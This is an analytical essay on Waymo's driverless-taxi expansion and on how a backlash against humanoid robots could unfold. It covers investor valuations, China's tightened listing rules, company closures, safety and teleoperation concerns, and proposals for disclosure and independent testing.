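Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, more than eleven years after Google started the project. On September 1, 2026, it was operating in 13 American metropolitan areas, according to *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). San Francisco had more than 1,200 of its cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, while some of the newest areas had only dozens. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

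California's regulator publishes better evidence of actual use. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo has more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car averages at most about 24 rides a day. That is too much use to be a demonstration. But the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which adds wear without earning fares.

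Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October. It reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, and it has raised $5 billion in debt for expansion, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Reaching 8,000 would require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo had already announced in March 2018 that it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars over the following few years, enough for a million trips a day. If it reaches 20,000 cars in 2027, it will be about five years late.

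People still help driverless cars. Brooks describes three groups: customer service agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. The gig workers earn around $20 for a small job.

This arrangement failed on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but sometimes sent a person a request to confirm this. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and so many sent requests at once that some waited in the road and blocked intersections. Waymo paused the service and said it would change the software to make its cars act more decisively in a power cut.

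The average amount of help each car needs can understate how many people Waymo needs to provide it. If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help a day, spread evenly, one person around the clock could handle all of it. If 200 of them need that minute at the same time, Waymo needs 200 people or some cars have to wait. A company running household humanoids with remote operators would have the same problem if most owners wanted the dishes done after dinner.

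Waymo had more setbacks in 2026. It pulled back from freeway driving in May after several safety incidents, and on July 4 its cars contributed to hours-long traffic jams in San Francisco as people gathered for the fireworks. The company still expanded to new cities.

### Where the damage stopped

| Case | Promise | What failed | Who lost | Did the damage spread? | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
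| ASIMO | A companion for daily life | Safety among people | Honda | Criticism did, after Fukushima; funding mostly didn't | Work on hands and legs |
| DARPA finals | Robots for disasters | Reliability and operators' control | No major investor | Ridicule, but little financial harm | People and companies that build humanoids |
| Baxter and Sawyer | Safe robots that are easy to teach | Precision | Investors and staff | No, a rival grew | The market and the patents |
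| Pepper | A robot for every home | Usefulness | SoftBank, later owners, staff | Little | Nao |
| Jibo and Anki | Companions and toys | Jibo's price and timing; Anki's funding | Investors, staff and some owners | Perhaps to other home robots | Little |
| Uber | Driverless taxis | Software, supervision, safety culture | Herzberg and her family; Uber | A few short pauses | The unit, at Aurora |
| Argo | Driverless cars for Ford and Volkswagen | Patience with the cost | Ford, Volkswagen, staff | It added to doubts about the industry | Some staff and technology, at its former owners |
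| Cruise | Large-scale taxi service in 2019 | A crash response and candor | The injured pedestrian; GM; staff | Not to Waymo's permits | Some staff and technology, at GM |

AI lost most of its funding during its winters, but no whole field did in any of these cases. Friendly home robots came closest. Three well-known makers disappeared within about a year: Jibo, Anki and Mayfield, a subsidiary that Bosch closed in 2018. Investors may have learned from one failure to avoid the next, but smart speakers hurt the whole category at the same time, so the two causes are hard to separate.

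Customers and officials could usually tell the companies apart. A factory that disliked Baxter could buy from Universal Robots. California licensed each driverless-car company separately, so it could suspend Cruise without stopping Waymo. Separate licensing also gave Waymo a reason to be open with regulators.

Driverless cars also needed a patient owner. Alphabet kept paying for Waymo after Uber, Ford and GM had given up. The previous winters suggest that a field with few sponsors is fragile, and Waymo's history fits this. If Alphabet had closed Waymo in 2022, people would probably now call driverless taxis in America a failure. Brooks thinks the American effort would still stop if both Waymo and Amazon's Zoox failed.

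The field's survival did not help most of its investors. Ford was right in 2016 that driverless taxis would come, but it lost billions backing Argo. Someone who correctly predicts that humanoids will be common in 2040 could likewise lose their whole investment in a company that closes in 2029.

### Where humanoids differ

Driving a taxi without a driver is very hard, but it is one main task. Engineers can count the miles between mistakes, and progress in one city helps in the next. A general-purpose humanoid has to learn many different tasks, so a company could spend five years getting one to load parts reliably and still have little to offer a nursing home. That variety also gives the company other ways to make money if general-purpose robots take longer than planned. Argo had nothing to sell until its cars could drive themselves, while a humanoid maker can use its robots to move totes,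 rent them out to dance or sell them to universities in the meantime.

Waymo also entered an existing market. Millions of people already paid for taxi rides, and passengers need no training to ride without a driver. Employers spend far more on manual labor than passengers spend on taxis, but each employer has to work out which tasks a robot can do, rearrange the work around it and supervise the result. Households aren't used to renting robot servants, as SoftBank discovered with Pepper.

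Humanoids are a smaller financial risk for buyers and manufacturers than driverless cars were because each unit costs less. The average humanoid costs just under $30,000, while most estimates for Waymo's earlier cars, including their sensors, were well over $100,000. A company can therefore test a few hundred robots without a parent company as rich as Alphabet, and the failure of one sponsor would matter less. Low prices also let robots spread before they are very useful. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over nine times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet, mostly to buyers who didn't need them for manual work.

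Humanoid robots come from many companies, and some are in places where no official has checked them. California could take Cruise's cars off the road because Cruise needed a state permit to run them. Most places don't require a warehouse to have a comparable permit for a humanoid, so after a serious accident the manufacturer and its customers would usually be the first to decide whether to switch off the other robots.

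## What could a backlash against humanoid robots look like, and has one begun?

A backlash could start in at least four ways: a serious accident, investors who stop funding humanoids, governments that cut robotics research, or a public that stops believing roboticists. By December 2026 the clearest signs of a backlash had come from China, where wild swings in one company's share price led regulators to hold back its competitors.

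### How much money is at stake

Western investment in humanoids and the AI that controls robots grew about twentyfold in two years. *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), by the venture capital firm F-Prime, puts it at $0.3 billion in 2023, $2.0 billion in 2024 and $6.1 billion in 2025, counting companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel.

Chinese companies have raised even more. City News Service's *Robotic Dreams Get Too Expensive for Investors* cites 172 deals worth 109.2 billion yuan ($16.4 billion) in the first half of 2026, but that total covers "embodied AI", which includes other kinds of robots. Figures from a different data provider, in The Standard's *China raises bar for humanoid robot IPO to cool the red-hot sector*, imply less than 71 billion yuan for the same period. Even the lower figure exceeds F-Prime's total for all of 2025.

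Investors value the leading companies at hundreds of times their yearly revenue. *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026) reports that Skild was valued at $14 billion in January 2026 after disclosing $30 million in revenue. The figures for Unitree come from Outlook Business' *Unitree IPO Stokes Fear That China’s Humanoid Robot Boom Is A Bubble*, except the November value, which is calculated from the share price.

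| Company | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility, 2026 listing | $2.5 billion | $1.8 million | About 1,400 |
| Skild, January 2026 | $14 billion | $30 million | About 470 |
| Unitree, August 2026 peak | $66 billion | $252 million | About 260 |
| Unitree, November 6, 2026 | About $39 billion | $252 million | About 155 |

Figure was valued at $39 billion in September 2025, when it had shipped about 150 robots in total, according to Nayler and Vickery (2026), in *Robots*. Unitree, which is profitable and shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 alone, was worth about the same in November 2026. Either Figure was greatly overvalued, or its investors expected its robots to do something that Unitree's can't.

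Agility has the highest ratio because it has hardly any revenue yet. According to *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026), Agility assumes in its investor materials that a customer pays roughly $8,500 a month per robot. At that price, $1.8 million would rent about 18 robots for a year.

Investors' largest bet on humanoids may be Tesla stock. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley attributed $60 of its $425 target for Tesla's share price to humanoid robots, according to The Daily Upside's *Investors Throw Side-Eye at Tesla’s Optimus-tic $1.4T Market Cap*. That is about 14% of the target. The same share of Tesla's market value at the time was roughly $200 billion, about twice the combined value of Figure, Skild and Unitree at the prices above. The investment firm ARK also attributes around 14% of Tesla's value to its humanoid, Optimus, but in 2031 and with a target of $4,400 a share, so its estimate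 in dollars is about ten times Morgan Stanley's (Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Analyst Ratings Hit Highest Since 2023*).

A late Optimus wouldn't necessarily make Tesla's shares fall sharply, because Tesla has other products, which most humanoid start-ups don't. In October 2026 the research firm Morningstar called Tesla's date for selling the robot potentially optimistic and forecast first sales only by the end of the decade. It still raised its estimate of a Tesla share's value from $450 to $475 because of the company's driving software, as Asianet Newsable's *TSLA, SPCX Slide Premarket* reports.

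### How a promise becomes a debt

Sociologists have studied why companies and researchers make promises they may not be able to keep. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, argue that expectations do more than describe the future. They attract money, staff and allies, so a forecast that many people share can help to make itself come true. Harro van Lente, one of the paper's four authors, had earlier described how a promise turns into an obligation. Roughly, it happens in four steps:

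1. An engineer or a company says that a technology could do something valuable.
2. Funders accept this and pay for the work, and for a while nobody demands a finished product.
3. Competitors adopt the same goal so as not to fall behind, and it becomes something the whole field is supposed to achieve.
4. Funders judge the results against the original promise.

Figure's valuation shows how far expectations can exceed what a company has delivered. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure forecasts more than 200,000 robots at work and $9 billion in revenue by 2029. Investors who bought in at a $39 billion valuation paid about four times that revenue, which is not unusual for a fast-growing technology company. If Figure brings in only a tenth of the forecast revenue, the same ratio would value it at about $4 billion. To justify the price investors paid, it has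 to sell over a thousand times as many robots as it had shipped by late 2025.

The third step is easiest to see in China. Leo Wang, a venture capitalist quoted in The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality*, said industrial robot makers were switching to humanoids, and some founders drew dozens of investors within weeks and refused the usual checks on their businesses. He called it "campaign-style innovation", a Chinese phrase for a rush into whatever the government favors.

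Many of the promises are also due at about the same time. Musk's main dates are around the end of 2027. In August 2026, the day after Unitree's shares began trading, its founder Wang Xingxing said that within two to three years a robot might do around 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar place (Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day*). Figure's forecast is for 2029. If these companies all miss their targets within two years of each other, investors will find it harder to blame one bad manager or design.

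People who build a technology are often less sure of it than people who pay for it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed this in a study of missile guidance. The most confident people supported the program without working on the details, while the engineers knew how the systems could fail and outside critics distrusted them. Borup and colleagues apply the idea to expectations in general.

The Humanoids Summit in Mountain View, California, in December 2025 fits this pattern quite well. Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that several builders there tried to calm people down. Nicolaus Radford, whose company Persona AI is developing a welding robot for a shipbuilder, urged the industry to be realistic about how quickly customers will adopt humanoids. Max Goncharov of RemBrain predicted that they would do only "a tiny layer of tasks in factories".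 Ani Kelkar of McKinsey said that people were watching videos of robots doing laundry and extrapolating to a butler that can do everything.

Some of these skeptics had a commercial interest. Jeff Mahler, who thought expectations of a near-term revolution were misplaced, is the technology chief of Ambi Robotics, which sells package-sorting machines. Musk and Adcock run companies that build humanoids and are among the most confident people in the field, so being close to the work evidently doesn't make everyone cautious, especially if they need to raise money.

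### If investors leave

Most humanoid makers spend far more than they earn, so they would fail quickly if investors stopped funding them. Their suppliers would fail next, including companies that make gears or touch sensors and companies that collect training data.

Some companies have already closed. K-Scale Labs, a California start-up that made low-priced humanoids with open designs, shut down in November 2025 when it couldn't raise more money. BAQ.kz's *Танцуют, но не работают* (2026), a Russian-language report based on Chinese media, counts more than 20 Chinese robot companies that closed or went into bankruptcy between February 2025 and September 2026. One was DeepBlue Robotics of Shanghai, which investors once valued at up to 14 billion yuan. It owed staff more than 23 million yuan in wages.

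These failures are not yet evidence of a backlash. Over the first eight months of 2026, Chinese robotics companies raised twice as much as in all of 2025, so investors were dropping some companies while giving much more to others. The closures also covered at least 11 kinds of robotics business, including pool-cleaning robots. The Robot Report's *2026 outlook* (2026) describes a similar mix in 2025, with closures and falling sales alongside record funding rounds.

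The trouble started during the boom for some makers of other robots. When Brooks sought money to meet demand for his company's wheeled robots, he was losing investment to humanoids that didn't yet work. Some venture capitalists asked why he would bother, since they expected humanoids to take over most human jobs in two years.

It is hard to tell from one founder's account how common this is. Dotan gives examples of companies that raised money without a humanoid. Zipline, a drone delivery company, was valued at $7.6 billion, and Matic raised $50 million for a robot vacuum cleaner. Brooks might even benefit if investors lose confidence in legged robots but still believe in wheeled ones.

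The Chinese stock market is a partial test of whether they would. City News Service followed three companies that mainly sell other robots:

| Company | Main business | Share price in autumn 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobot | Robotic arms | 80% below its peak, 11% below its offering price | Revenue up 107%, larger loss |
| Geekplus | Warehouse robots | 81% below its January high, 62% below its offering price | Revenue up 25%, orders up 35.5% |
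| Yunji | Hotel delivery robots | 72% below its offering price | – |

Share prices also fell at companies that don't specialize in humanoids, including Dobot and Geekplus. But both had introduced humanoids of their own, and Dobot's shares had soared partly for that reason. The two companies' shares fell at different times, for reasons that included ordinary losses and early shareholders selling. Customers don't seem to have bought less, since both companies' revenue kept growing.

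### China's warning and what followed

On November 27, 2025, China's main economic planning agency warned of a possible bubble in humanoids. The government promotes the technology and rarely expresses concern about it in public. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reports that the agency was concerned that very similar robots from more than 150 companies could flood the market and squeeze out real research. Goldman Sachs had recently warned that factories were expanding without actual orders, according to SpaceDaily's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025).

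Investors were not put off. According to The Standard, investment in the second quarter of 2026 was more than six times that of a year earlier. Unitree then sold shares in Shanghai at 150.80 yuan each. On August 19, their first day of trading, the shares reached 1,100 yuan and closed at 845. Four trading days later they had lost about 45%. They fell to about 404 yuan in mid-October but had recovered to about 657 by November 6.

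Anyone who got shares at the offering price still had a large gain, but hardly any small investors got them. Small investors had applied for 8,000 times as many shares as were available to them, so most had to buy on the market at several times the offering price. Chen Wensheng, a small-business owner in Hainan, had bought into the technology rally partly because the state seemed to back companies like Unitree. He told Reuters that he and his friends now had losses (Ya Libnan (2026)).

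Much of the swing in Unitree's share price had little to do with robots. Newly listed Chinese shares had gained an average of 226% on their first day over the previous three years, and those of the memory-chip maker CXMT had gained 466% in July, according to The Straits Times' *China robot maker Unitree’s post-listing slump sparks bubble fears*. The later fall was part of a wider crash in which Shanghai's STAR50 index of technology companies lost 40% in less than four months and some makers of optical parts for data centers lost about 60%. But Unitree's growth had also slowed, with revenue more than quadrupling in 2025 and rising only about 49% in the first half of 2026 (Global Times' *What’s behind robotics firm’s stock halving from its debut peak*).

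The effect on other humanoid companies is better evidence of a backlash. In September, Reuters' sources said that regulators had used informal guidance to hold back some humanoid listings, mainly because of Unitree's volatile start. One source called such listings effectively frozen, while another described a slowdown. The Standard gives three reported conditions for companies that want to list:

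- **Revenue.** It must be sustainable and include commercial orders.
- **Losses.** They must be narrowing, with a three-year forecast.
- **Technology.** The company must own core parts such as the robot's "brain" or hands.

Investors in private companies became more cautious too. Wang, the venture capitalist, said some valuations had already fallen 30% to 50%. In late October, shareholders in some companies were offering to sell their shares at 65% to 80% of the previous funding round's price, and Microintelligence postponed its listing.

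China has therefore had a small backlash. At least six humanoid makers that were preparing to list now face stricter requirements, largely because of how another company's shares performed. They have lost some access to funding but are still allowed to build and sell robots. The regulators also had good reason to be stricter, because some of these companies earn much of their revenue from projects that local governments pay for.

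### If governments cut robotics research

University laboratories would suffer most from cuts in public funding, because few have customers. A government embarrassed by humanoids might also cut funding for surgical robots or artificial hands, much as British officials lost confidence in all of AI after the Lighthill report.

The loss might not be apparent for decades. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives an example from his career. A robot that makes a map as it moves gradually loses track of where it is. In 1985, Brooks and two researchers in Toulouse independently proposed that it could correct both its position and the map whenever it recognized a place it had already visited. Hundreds of people then worked on the problem for about 20 years, and cheap computer chips have since made the camera-based version practical on a large scale. Drones, farm robots and the warehouse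 robots Brooks sells now rely on it. A funding cut in the 1990s could have stopped this work halfway, and few private investors would have waited for the result.

Brooks suspects that technology companies and investors would reach their goals sooner if they cut their spending on training humanoids by four-fifths and gave the remaining fifth to universities. A fifth of F-Prime's total for 2025 is about $1.2 billion. Brooks has no experiment to support this guess, and he spent much of his career at a university. But funding would probably hold up better in a market crash if it were spread across many laboratories working on different problems.

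A collapse of humanoid companies would also hurt laboratories whose public funding stayed the same, because they would lose their source of cheap humanoids if the Chinese manufacturers went out of business.

In China, public money supports humanoid robot companies' sales as well as their research. A source told The Straits Times that local governments may provide 80% to 90% of the initial investment in joint ventures, and that these ventures and robot training centers had generated significant revenue for some companies. If local governments stopped paying, a company could lose an investor and a customer at the same time. The source thought some valuations could fall by 60% to 70%.

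### If a robot hurts, spies on or misleads someone

Household robots could cause kinds of harm that chatbots can't. In a Harper's article excerpted by Longreads, James Vincent imagines a robot that pours boiling water into a baby's cup, or puts a hamper of laundry into the washing machine with the cat still inside. Companies would also need remote access to fix the robots, and an attacker who gained the same access could move a robot around the house or have it open the front door. Fortune reported that by early 2026 a man had accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuum cleaners.

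If a humanoid robot injured someone, other manufacturers could lose customers even if their robots were safer. Insurers might charge more for any robot that works near people, including wheeled ones. Few humanoid makers have the separate permits that protected Cruise's competitors.

The best-known legal case so far concerns a safety warning rather than an injury. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. According to Thubron, he says he told executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. He also claims that Figure showed investors a safety plan and then "gutted" it in the same month that it closed a large funding round. Figure denies this and says it dismissed him for poor performance. If the court agrees with him, investors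 will have reason to ask every humanoid company whether it has kept its safety plan.

Hidden teleoperation poses less danger to people, but it could badly damage trust. At a demonstration in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus handing out water bottles appeared to take off a headset that wasn't there, and then fell over. Viewers suspected it was copying a remote operator. Tesla's shares fell a few percent the following Monday, but Morgan Stanley had just downgraded the company, mainly because of weak car sales. The bank still valued the robots at $60 a share, so the suspicion seems to have cost Tesla little.

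If a company turned out to be hiding its robots' remote operators, the public might assume that every robot has one. That could also hurt companies that are open about remote help, such as 1X.

### If people stop believing roboticists

A loss of trust in robotics would be the slowest kind of backlash and the hardest to measure. Roboticists with a good product would struggle to convince buyers, officials might ignore honest warnings about safety, and fewer students might choose the field.

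Before the current boom, the share of EU residents with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 61% in 2017, according to Eurobarometer surveys, although the later survey also asked about AI. Humanoids were rarely in the news in those years, so people can turn against robots for reasons unrelated to humanoids, such as fear for their jobs.

In China, experts close to the government are trying to protect the industry's reputation by separating it from Unitree's share price. Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO stock pullback tests how investors value humanoid robot pioneer commercialization* quotes one expert who calls the drop "a healthy correction". But the state-run newspaper also prints doubts. Pan Helin, an adviser to China's industry ministry, said the real boom might come next year or in a decade, because humanoids struggle to outperform industrial robots in factories and robot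 vacuums in homes. Admitting this uncertainty early may preserve more trust than insisting on a date for the boom.

### Why a backlash might stay small

The Chinese government remains committed to humanoids. It has stopped some companies from selling shares but has not told them to stop building robots, and it wants the survivors to find independent customers. An official research institute expects the market to weed out companies and projects without real value over the next two to three years. This could strengthen the industry, but it would also make the industry more dependent on one government, and the AI winters were worst where a few sponsors paid for almost everything.

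Elsewhere the funders are more varied. They include venture capital firms, chip makers, carmakers, SoftBank and the stock market, and they are unlikely to give up on the same day. Many of them expect most of their investments to fail. Suppose a company will either be worth *W* or nothing. Ignoring the wait, an investor who pays a valuation of *V* breaks even if the chance of success is at least

*p* = *V* / *W*

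If success would make Figure worth $400 billion, a $39 billion valuation makes sense even if its chance of success is only about 10%. An investor who thought a robot company had a 90% chance of failing would therefore not be very surprised if it failed.

The formula also shows why prices can collapse without bad news from a laboratory. If investors lower their estimate of the chance of success from 10% to 5%, the company is worth half as much. A long wait also raises the chance investors need. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year and expects to wait eight years needs a chance of about 42%. Few skeptics would put it that high, so investors' willingness to wait matters more than their willingness to take risks.

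Since its forecast about humanoid funding turned out to be wrong, State of AI has treated commercial success and investment as separate questions whose answers can differ for several years.

Even failed humanoid projects can produce cheaper motors, better hands and control software for other robots. Nearly half of Unitree's revenue in 2025 came from other products, including four-legged robots and parts.

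Progress in robot-control software may not depend on humanoid companies. In November 2026 OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team and said it was moving the researchers into its main research group because general AI models now seem the best route to general-purpose robots, according to UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team*. In a simulated manipulation test by Nvidia, an agent based on OpenAI's Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51% for the best specialized robot model. If models built for other purposes can control robots, this research will continue even without investment in humanoids.

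### What could reduce the risk

A company could set its targets in stages, promising one useful job at one site, then a renewed contract, then a second site, and leave the household butler out of its forecasts. In *State of Robotics H1 2024* (2024), F-Prime advised start-ups to set realistic expectations because robotics always takes more time and money than they think. It added that, after the first round of funding, investors want robots in production and won't count pilots or letters of intent. By that standard, Apptronik's letter of intent with GXO for up to 1,000 robots won't count until GXO orders some. Schneider (2026) reports in *Tesla-Aktie* that in August 2026 Morgan Stanley was likewise still looking for evidence of progress on Optimus beyond comments about the start of production.

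A cautious company may lose its funding to a bolder one, so investors or regulators have to impose the targets on every company. China's new listing rules do this, but a company can meet a revenue target with orders from a friendly local government. The rules also favor companies that rent out dancing robots over those that still need years of expensive work on robot hands. State of AI's list of things to watch would be harder to satisfy with demonstrations. It includes whether customers renew their contracts, how many hours the robots work and how often people have to step in.

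Disclosing teleoperation would cost little and could start immediately. Companies could label every video to show whether a person was controlling the robot, publish the minutes of human help per hour of work, and tell buyers who can see through the cameras in their homes. They would need to define human help carefully. California made companies that tested driverless cars report how often a person took over, but the companies counted these events differently and drove on different roads, so the numbers were hard to compare. A simple label on each video would avoid most of this problem, and it would be much easier to prove that a label was false than that a forecast was exaggerated.

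**Independent tests.** Prosus Ventures' *Robotics report* (2026) calls the lack of standard benchmarks the one gap that holds the whole field back. AI models that write code improved quickly partly because anyone could test them on the same problems. Robot tests are slower, but one person could run a hundred tasks, with 20 five-minute attempts at each, in about 167 hours, or a month of work.

The testers would have to choose the objects and keep the tasks secret until the day of the test, or companies would train for them. Results might be embarrassing at first, as they were at DARPA's finals in 2015. Companies with the most impressive videos have the least reason to volunteer, but large customers such as GXO can insist by refusing to order a robot that hasn't taken the test.
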